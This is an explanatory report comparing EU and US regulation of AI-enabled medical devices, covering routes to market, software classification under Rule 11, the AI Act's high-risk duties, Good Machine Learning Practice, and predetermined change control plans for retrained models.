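# How the European Union and the United States regulate AI-enabled medical devices

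## How an AI-enabled device gets to market in each system

An AI-enabled medical device relies on artificial intelligence for its medical function. Some of these devices are pure software, such as a program that points out polyps during a colonoscopy. Others are machines that contain AI, such as a CT scanner that uses a neural network to remove noise from its images. In the United States, the maker usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for drugs and devices, before selling the device. In the European Union, the maker needs a CE marking, by which it declares that the device meets EU law. For most medical software, the maker may use the marking only after an independent organisation has assessed its work.

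The EU and the United States both built their medical device rules around hardware, and neither has a separate route to market for AI-enabled devices. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will add requirements to those of device law, which every manufacturer must already meet.

### What makes software a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), it is one if the maker intends people to use it for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. The MDR defines this "intended purpose" as the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in sales and advertising material, and in its clinical evaluation.

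US law works in much the same way and uses the term "intended use". FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software that analyses retinal images to control access to a building is not a device. The software would be a device if it analysed the same images for signs of eye disease.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the EU's national authorities sit, turned the European definition of a medical device into a series of questions in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The questions are whether the software does more to data than store, transmit or look it up, whether it acts for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose of its own. Invoicing software and medical atlases do not qualify. Software that raises the contrast around a finding to help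 a doctor decide what to do qualifies, while software that changes the same image for cosmetic reasons generally does not. The possible harm from a malfunction does not affect whether software qualifies. The maker considers risk afterwards, when working out which class the device belongs to.

### One agency and 51 notified bodies

In the United States, the FDA classifies types of device, writes the rules for each type and reviews manufacturers' submissions. The EU divides this work among several bodies. Member states designate notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess devices and issue certificates, and a manufacturer applies to one of them. National authorities oversee the notified bodies and enforce the rules on the market. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation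 of the law.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to revise the MDR (COM(2025) 1023), counts 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for its sister law on laboratory diagnostics. Very few had been designated when the MDR took effect in May 2021. The resulting bottleneck helps explain why transitional rules let some older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028. The Commission concedes that practice still varies across the EU and that manufacturers cannot predict well enough how long certification will take.

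### The American routes: 510(k), De Novo and PMA

The United States classifies medical devices by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as manufacturing quality rules. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices require premarket approval. *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives medical gloves as an example of class I, CT scanners of class II and stents of class III.

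Any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically falls into class III, the most strictly regulated class, however harmless it is. It stays there until the FDA reclassifies it or finds it substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device that does not need premarket approval. Two of the three main routes to market take a device out of class III.

The most common US route is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The maker picks a legally marketed device, called a predicate, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The review does not reassess the predicate itself. Each cleared device can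 in turn serve as a predicate, so a new device may be many steps removed from the first one in its chain. Muehlematter and colleagues traced many AI devices back through their predicates to devices with no AI in them.

De Novo classification is for a low- to moderate-risk device that has no predicate. Its maker must show that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new classification regulation and product code, and competitors can then use the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that, of 40 De Novo grants on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, 22 created product codes that later received a total of 181 clearances through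 the 510(k).

Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for high-risk devices. The maker has to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical studies, rather than by comparison with another device.

The table sets Alshahrani's counts beside the review times in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 devices authorised by 2024.

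| Route | What the maker shows | Entries on the FDA's list, 1995 to June 2026 | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | That general and special controls suffice for a new kind of device | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| PMA | Safety and effectiveness, from the device's own evidence | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

The counts are of authorisations, so a product with several cleared versions appears several times. The FDA does not present its list as exhaustive. The findings barely changed when Alshahrani merged the repeats into 1,195 separate devices. Radiology raises the overall 510(k) share. Only 1.5% of radiology entries went through De Novo or PMA, against 11.2% of the rest, presumably because radiology companies have so many predicates to choose from.

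In practice, a 510(k) often involves little clinical evidence. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review of authorisations up to June 2024, examined the submission summaries of 717 radiology devices. Makers had tested 33 of them (5%) prospectively and 56 (8%) with a human in the loop. Across specialties, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found details of a study for 368 of 691 devices, and a randomised trial for six. Such limited evidence is harder to excuse for software that influences a diagnosis than for some other devices. About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are imaging systems such as scanners and ultrasound machines, and a trial with patients may be a poor way to test features such as noise reduction.

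### The European route: Rule 11, the file and the certificate

The EU has four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). The maker determines a device's class by applying the classification rules in an annex of the MDR to the purpose it intends for the device. No device is placed in class III by default.

Rule 11, which the website Lexaris reproduces, is the most important classification rule for software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions falls into class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes also starts in class IIa. All other software falls into class I, where the maker can generally declare conformity without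 a notified body. Most medical AI software informs diagnosis or treatment, so few makers can expect their software to fall into class I.

Once the device's class is settled, the maker assembles technical documentation. This describes the device and its design, sets out the risk analysis and test results, and shows how the device meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. Some of these requirements set the order for dealing with risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR's full title, the maker must first eliminate the risks it can, then add protective measures such as alarms against those it cannot, and finally tell users about any risk that remains.

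The file also contains a clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers clinical data on the device, or on one it can show to be equivalent, and argues that the data support the device's safety and claimed benefits. The maker must keep the evaluation up to date for as long as the device is on sale. For class III devices, the MDR also requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study of the device in people, unless an exception applies. According to the MDCG, a maker without clinical evidence for a medical claim may not CE mark its software for that claim. American law has no such general requirement for a 510(k), and in January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of stand-alone software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports.

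For devices in class IIa and above, the maker applies to a notified body, which audits the maker's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation for every class III device and a sample of class IIa and IIb devices. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and can sell the device throughout the EU.

COM(2025) 1023 would reverse the approach of Rule 11 by starting software in class I and moving it up according to how serious the patient's situation is and whether the output merely informs clinical management or drives it. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a Commission official told a conference the aim is to match class to clinical risk and to keep software with little effect on patients from being classed too high. The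 same official admitted that it had been difficult to put a risk matrix into legal language. The draft reflects that difficulty, since it assigns even "a non-serious situation" to class IIa, which makes it hard to tell what would remain in class I. The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. The proposal was still in the legislative process in March 2026, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

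### A worked example: marking lung nodules on chest X-rays

Suppose a company has software that examines a chest X-ray and draws a box around anything that might be a lung nodule, a small growth that can be an early cancer. A radiologist looks at the image and the boxes and writes the report.

In the United States, 21 CFR 892.2070, the regulation on medical image analyzers, describes this product almost word for word. The FDA moved such software from class III, where it needed a PMA, to class II in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). The agency cited nearly 20 years of experience with these products and ten years without any reports of problems to its device-reporting system.

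The maker files a 510(k), names a predicate and shows that the device meets the special controls. It must describe the algorithm and its limitations, and specify its test methods and datasets in advance. The results must show that the device improves the performance of the people reading the images. This is a stricter requirement than good accuracy on a stored dataset, and the 8% figure above suggests that few radiology devices have had to meet a similar one. The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or images from particular equipment, to estimate performance in each. The labelling must describe the situations in which the device may fail.

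A small change in the claims would put the device under a different regulation. If the maker advertised the software as moving urgent cases up the radiologist's queue, it would be a triage device under section 892.2080. If the software gave a numerical risk of disease, it would probably come under section 892.2060. There is also an older product code for chest X-ray detection under section 892.2050, according to FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*. It would therefore help the maker to confirm with FDA which regulation applies before choosing a predicate.

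The imaging AI firm Harrison.ai backed a petition to exempt four types of radiology software, including image analyzers, from the 510(k) under certain conditions, so that a company already holding one clearance might skip the next. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. As evidence, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that over several years it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one such product code, each time partly over performance testing, and that many of those makers had earlier authorisations. The petitioner had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device went wrong. The FDA answered that nobody may know the true state of a patient's disease until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. It pointed makers instead towards predetermined change control plans, through which it authorises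 specified future changes in advance.

No EU rule mentions lung nodules, so the software's class has to be inferred. The software provides information for a diagnostic decision, which puts it in at least class IIa. Because a missed cancer can kill, the plain words of Rule 11 put it in class III. *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes an MDCG example that puts software for cancer diagnosis in class III. The maker could argue for class IIb on the ground that its product only draws boxes and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. That argument has some merit, but the maker has to persuade a notified body, and the difference matters because class III requires a clinical investigation. Under the Commission's draft, the same product would probably be in class IIb if the boxes "drive" the management of a suspected cancer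 and class IIa if they "inform" it, which rather supports COCIR's complaint.

Whichever class applies, the maker submits its quality system, technical documentation and clinical evaluation to the notified body. The maker can reuse a reader study run for the FDA in the clinical evaluation. The MDR has no counterpart to the American special controls, a published list of what the maker has to prove about this kind of software. Instead, the maker proposes what counts as enough evidence, and the notified body accepts that or asks for more.

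### A harder case: recommending treatment to a doctor

Software that advises a doctor on treatment plainly has a medical purpose. In the United States it may still fall outside device law, because Congress removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an electrocardiograph.
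2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a published study.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The nodule software fails the first criterion. By contrast, one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device is a program that takes a patient's cancer diagnosis and demographics from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies and gives the oncologist a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs. The maker files nothing with the agency, provided that the oncologist has time to weigh the advice and can see which studies the ranking is based on and how the maker selected them. Software that uses machine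 learning can also fall outside the device definition if the maker explains in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm.

In the EU, the program is a medical device because it works on an individual patient's data and its purpose is treatment. The MDR has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Rule 11 puts the program in at least class IIa, and most naturally in class III, since the wrong chemotherapy can cause death or irreversible harm. An American hospital can buy the program without any regulator having reviewed it, but a notified body must certify it before a German hospital can. COCIR's alternative wording for Rule 11 would make oversight by a health professional a factor in choosing the class. That would adopt part of the American reasoning, though the software would still be a device.

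The FDA has also recently changed how it treats clinical decision support software. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency was imposing conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In January 2026 the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This policy can cover software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. The protection is weaker than the statutory exclusion because the product is still legally a device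 and the FDA could change its policy again.

Small changes can bring a product back under full oversight. If the antibiotic software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device that the FDA means to regulate. So is software that helps to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient, even if it uses only the radiologist's written findings, because a doctor in a hurry cannot check the reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and says it increases under time pressure. Poor disclosure can also make software a regulated device. One of the agency's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because the maker does not adequately explain which information the program uses, how independent the test data were of the training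 data, or what a given recommendation was based on.

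## Rules aimed at the AI itself: the AI Act and Good Machine Learning Practice

Besides device law, the EU has the AI Act, which regulates the AI itself. The United States has no equivalent statute for devices. The FDA relies instead on guidance and on Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP), ten voluntary principles it helped write.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in many sectors, from recruitment to law enforcement. It bans some AI practices and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems.

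### Which devices are high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, medical AI is high-risk if it is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device needs a third-party assessment, which under the MDR is done by a notified body. MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025) applies these conditions to each class of device. It is a non-binding set of questions and answers, written with the Artificial Intelligence Board, a similar group of national representatives for the AI Act. All devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body's assessment. So do class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments, but other class I devices do not. Because Rule 11 puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, most AI-enabled devices are high-risk.

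The lung nodule software is therefore high-risk whether it is in class IIb or class III. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is also high-risk, although it may not be a device in the United States.

The manufacturer first works out a device's MDR class, and whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply depends on that class. The high-risk label does not affect the class. If the Commission's draft of Rule 11 moved some software down to class I, that software would generally no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

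A hospital that builds an AI tool solely for its own use can also stay outside the AI Act's high-risk category, because in-house devices need no notified body if they meet certain conditions in the MDR. Such a tool may pose the same risks to patients as one inside the category, and MDCG 2025-6 promises further guidance on in-house tools.

AI built into a larger machine may or may not count as a safety component under the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI from this category if it serves only purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health. The maker of a CT scanner might argue that its noise-reducing neural network only optimises performance, but a notified body could reply that the network endangers patients if it smooths away a small tumour.

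### One assessment for both laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker follows the MDR conformity assessment, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. These requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The 2026 amendment states explicitly that the notified body must also assess the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

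The maker of the nodule software keeps one quality system and one technical file and adds AI material to both. It would have to explain, for example, how it chose its training X-rays and what it did about bias. MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules still apply, so a notified body may certify some class IIa and IIb devices without having read their AI documentation.

A notified body that already assesses medical devices may check AI requirements only if the authorities have verified that it meets certain conditions of the AI Act, and it must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. That deadline is worth watching because designation under the MDR was slow.

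The high-risk duties apply to devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Legislators delayed them because the technical standards for showing compliance were late and national authorities were not ready. A device model already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. MDCG 2025-6 had been stricter, applying the cutoff to each unit by its own date of sale. The new rule gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and to put off major redesigns afterwards, even when retraining could improve the software.

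Some of the Act's duties already apply, regardless of the device's class. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules on AI literacy took effect in February 2025 and the transparency rules for new systems in August 2026. If a device interacts directly with people, the transparency rules require its maker to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

### How the AI Act compares with GMLP

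GMLP dates from October 2021, when the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators including those of the EU and the US write common documents, issued its own version in January 2025, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), known as N88.

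N88 keeps the ten-part structure and most of the ideas of the 2021 version. The first principle, which originally covered only multidisciplinary expertise, now begins with a sound understanding of the device's intended purpose. The introduction also covers generative AI and warns that manufacturers may build on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose origins they do not control.

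The table matches the AI Act's main duties with the principles in N88.

| Subject | AI Act | GMLP principles in N88 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must look for bias and address it. | Data represent the intended patients (3). Test data are independent of training data (4). The reference standard suits the purpose (5). |
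| Human oversight | The maker must design the system so that people can supervise it and step in. | The maker assesses how people and the AI perform together, including the risk of over-reliance (7). |
| Information for users | Instructions must enable users to interpret the output and use the system properly. | Users learn about subgroup performance, training and test data, known limitations and, where possible, the basis of the output (9). |
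| Monitoring | The maker must collect and analyse performance data throughout the device's life, following a written plan. | The maker monitors models in use and controls the risks of retraining (10). |

The two texts are closest on data. MDCG repeats much of the third GMLP principle almost word for word, including its list of patient characteristics. On bias, GMLP mainly covers models that perform worse for some groups of patients, whereas the AI Act also covers discrimination and harm to fundamental rights. The Act lets makers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find bias if other data is not enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

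The AI Act regulates how a device is designed for human oversight, while GMLP recommends testing how well people and the device perform together. Suppose the nodule software lets a radiologist dismiss any box with one click, but tired radiologists accept every box. The design allows for oversight, but a study of radiologists using the software might show that the oversight fails. For this type of software, the FDA's special controls already make such testing a legal requirement, because the maker must show that the device improves readers' performance.

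More human control does not always make a device safer. The MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not let a person intervene at a critical point if that would put the patient at risk.

### Duties with no counterpart in GMLP

Several of the AI Act's duties go beyond the ten GMLP principles. The clearest example is that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the maker and the authorities can trace what happened when something goes wrong. GMLP recommends monitoring but does not mention automatic logs.

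The AI Act also imposes duties on a hospital that uses an AI system under its own authority, which the Act calls a "deployer". The hospital must monitor how the system works and, where relevant, inform the maker. It must also take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. GMLP addresses the development of devices and gives hospitals no tasks.

A third difference concerns suppliers. If the maker of a high-risk device builds it on another company's AI model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

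GMLP does not require registration. The duty to register devices comes from the MDR rather than the AI Act, whose registration rules cover the stand-alone uses in its Annex III, such as recruitment.

The AI Act is binding law, and authorities can fine companies that break it. N88 is not binding and describes its principles as "a call to action" to standards bodies, regulators and others. The FDA can still ask an American maker for much of the same evidence when it reviews a submission.

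### N93: the principles as a life cycle

On 7 April 2026, the forum published a draft that expands the ten principles into practical advice, the IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), or N93. It divides a device's life into eight steps:

1. Planning and design
2. Data collection and management
3. Model building and tuning
4. Verification and validation, including clinical evaluation
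5. Deployment
6. Operations and monitoring
7. Real-world performance evaluation
8. Sunsetting, the withdrawal of the device from use

A table links each step to the relevant GMLP principles. Much of the advice is more concrete than N88's. At the planning stage, the maker should consider whether a simpler, rules-based program would do the job better than AI. Before clinicians rely on a device, the maker can run it in "silent" mode, in which it processes real cases without showing clinicians the results. Once the device is in use, frequent overrides by clinicians may point to a problem even if the model's technical performance looks normal. The draft also warns that clinicians may gradually lose knowledge by relying on AI, a risk that a short study before launch could easily miss.

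N93 comes closer to the AI Act than N88 does. It has a separate section on human oversight, including the ability to override or interrupt the AI, but it says only that detailed logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and user actions "may be beneficial". It leaves legal responsibility for monitoring with the maker, while recognising that hospitals may collect much of the data. The IMDRF states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance and "does not imply a convergence of regulations across jurisdictions". A maker that followed every step of N93 would therefore still have to prove compliance separately in each market.

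### What the FDA has written about AI

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions. According to HLC's *AI as health care*, a commentary on the agency's policy, the draft's main recommendations are that makers explain the model's architecture, validate it in representative populations, address bias early and monitor performance after launch. Most of this overlaps with GMLP, but the draft ties these recommendations to the documents makers submit to the FDA.

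The FDA received 48 submissions on the draft, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some objected that it covered every kind of AI and suggested limiting it to more advanced types. The FDA placed the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. The B-list contains guidance the agency intends to publish as resources permit, whereas the A-list contains its priorities, according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. Medmarc thought the final version might not appear until late 2026. The final version would not be binding, since FDA guidance contains recommendations rather than legal duties.

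The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not even draft guidance. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, these devices are difficult to regulate because they may accept open-ended questions, perform many tasks and give varying answers, some of them convincing but false. This makes it hard to define the limits of a device's intended use. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

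The discussion paper assesses risk by what the software does and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates the range of functions with a health risk score at one end and software that prescribes medication by itself at the other. Risk rises as the software becomes more directive or autonomous and as the consequences of an error become more serious. The scheme resembles the Commission's draft of Rule 11, and COCIR's complaint that the draft is too open to interpretation could apply here too.

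Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three gaps:

- The paper does not explain which generative AI products are medical devices in the first place.
- It does not say how much evidence a maker would need at each level of risk.
- It does not connect the two axes to the existing device classes I, II and III.

The first gap may matter most to developers, because a product that is not a device needs no FDA review at all.

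The FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach to review before sale. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) compares this approach with how health systems evaluate and credential clinicians. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade would depend on how well the monitoring works and whether the FDA can enforce it. The FDA says its paper does not address whether the agency's existing legal powers would be enough.

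The paper also proposes letting developers of foundation models file information with the FDA, which device makers could refer to in their own submissions with the developer's permission. Developers could then show sensitive details to the regulator without revealing them to their customers. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device. Filing would be voluntary, whereas in the EU the model supplier will have to sign an agreement with the maker of a high-risk device.

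### The dispute over double regulation

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that the high-risk test refers to, in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by a law in Section A, alongside that law. For products covered by a law in Section B, almost none of these duties apply directly. Legislators or the Commission must instead write similar requirements into the product law, and makers have no equivalent AI duties until then.

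The MDR has been in Section A from the start. Industry associations, including MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, wanted a single route to market through device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 that would have moved device law to Section B. Disagreement over Annex I then delayed a deal that observers had expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. On 7 May, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a compromise that kept device law in Section A and moved only machinery to Section B.

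Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave the device industry a concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules that limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. These rules may not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of requirements.

The argument for Section B is that the MDR and the AI Act overlap. Both require a quality management system, risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. A maker can combine the paperwork, but it still has to show that it complies with each law, and its notified body needs a second designation. Under a single law, makers would also not have to reconcile two sets of definitions, such as the "user" in the MDR and the "deployer" in the AI Act.

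The case for Section A is that the MDR, as MDCG notes, does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 name several such risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and describe the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. Legislators could write AI requirements into the MDR, but the example of machinery suggests that some of the AI Act's requirements might be lost. The Commission must add the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting to machinery law, but it is not required to add the article on deployers. If legislators followed the same pattern for medical devices, hospitals could lose the duties that the AI Act gives them as deployers.

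The argument that the AI Act overlaps with the MDR is strongest for quality systems and documentation, where the AI Act already lets device makers combine the work required by both laws. It is weaker for logging, bias in training data and the duties of hospitals, because the MDR is much less specific about them.

COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's plan to revise the MDR, would move device law to Section B. Taylor Wessing called the question "settled" after the May compromise, but the same note identifies this proposal as the main forum for resolving it. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report dated 5 June, shows that four weeks after the compromise several governments supported limiting the AI Act for devices. Some also wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements within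 device law. Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027 and would then have to agree a text with the Council. Makers and notified bodies therefore have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the AI Act will still apply to devices in full by then.

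## Changing a model after authorisation

The FDA or a notified body assesses one version of a device. If the maker later retrains the model, hospitals run software that nobody outside the company has assessed. The new version may be better, worse, or better for most patients and worse for some. Leaving the model unchanged is also risky because, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains, patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions shift over time, and a fixed model gradually loses accuracy.

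### Which changes need a new review

Neither system reviews every update. Each law has its own threshold.

| Law | Change that needs a new review | What the maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| US, 510(k) devices | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | A new 510(k) |
| US, PMA devices | One that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions | A PMA supplement |
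| MDR, Annex IX, section 4.10 | One that could affect safety and performance, or the conditions prescribed for use | The notified body's approval, by a supplement to the certificate or a new conformity assessment |
| AI Act | An unplanned one that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose (a "substantial modification") | A new conformity assessment |

The PMA test is stricter than the 510(k) test because it applies even when a change's effect is not significant. For changes below these thresholds, an American manufacturer only has to record the change in its quality system, although a PMA holder must also include it in a periodic report to the FDA.

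Under the MDR, the rules for changes depend on the type of certificate. Section 4.10 applies where the notified body has certified the technical documentation of the particular device, which mainly means class III. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the certificate covers the maker's quality system. In those cases, Annex VII requires the notified body to have procedures and contracts for assessing changes to, among other things, a device's design and intended use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes change management under the MDR as mainly a matter of notified body oversight and quality systems. Two makers with similar software may therefore have agreed to somewhat different reporting rules with their notified bodies.

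MDCG 2020-3, the EU guidance on "significant changes", covers only "legacy" devices, which are still on sale under certificates that predate the MDR. It helps determine whether such a device can keep its transitional status, but does not define which changes to an MDR-certified device need approval.

Substantial modification under the AI Act also does not match any concept in the MDR. MDCG calls it "an autonomous concept", so an update can cross the threshold in one law and not the other. If an update to the lung nodule software accidentally stopped it from keeping logs, the software would find nodules as well as before but would no longer meet the AI Act's logging requirement. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and MDCG expects to need a further assessment of how they apply to devices.

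The AI Act can also move the maker's duties to someone else. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, the Act's word for the maker (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026). A hospital that retrained the nodule software on its own patients' data could become its provider.

### The American change control plan

A maker that expects to retrain a model every year does not want to file a 510(k) each time. The FDA proposed in a 2019 discussion paper that the maker describe its future changes in the first submission, and that the agency review them together with the device. Congress gave this predetermined change control plan (PCCP) a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device statute. A change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement. The section covers devices of every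 type, with or without software.

The FDA published its guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025. The reissued version covers the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. The guidance is not binding, but the limits that come from section 515C are binding.

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency is willing to consider models that update themselves, but it suggests that makers limit how much such a model can change.

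The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test data away from the people and processes that train the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the data.
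- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, the statistics and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The maker compares the new version with the original and with the most recent version.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker will install the update, tell users about it, revise the labelling and monitor the result.

The maker compares each new version with the original because small losses in performance could otherwise add up unnoticed. If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release that change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan.

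In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits of each change against its risks, including unintended bias. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a PCCP to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The device had received De Novo authorisation with the plan. The retrained version had to meet the same statistical endpoints for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups.

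### What a plan cannot cover

Section 515C does not allow a plan to take a device outside its intended use. A device cleared through the 510(k) pathway must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA says a plan should generally stay within the device's indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for, because most changes to these indications would be hard to judge in advance.

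*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises several of the guidance's examples of changes that a plan can and cannot cover. A plan could let a maker retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but not add a claim that the software predicts something new. The maker of a tool for examining skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but would need a new submission to add thermal images or offer the tool directly to patients.

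Makers have to follow the plan exactly. If a maker releases a significant change that departs from it, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to seize it or get an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually needs a new submission.

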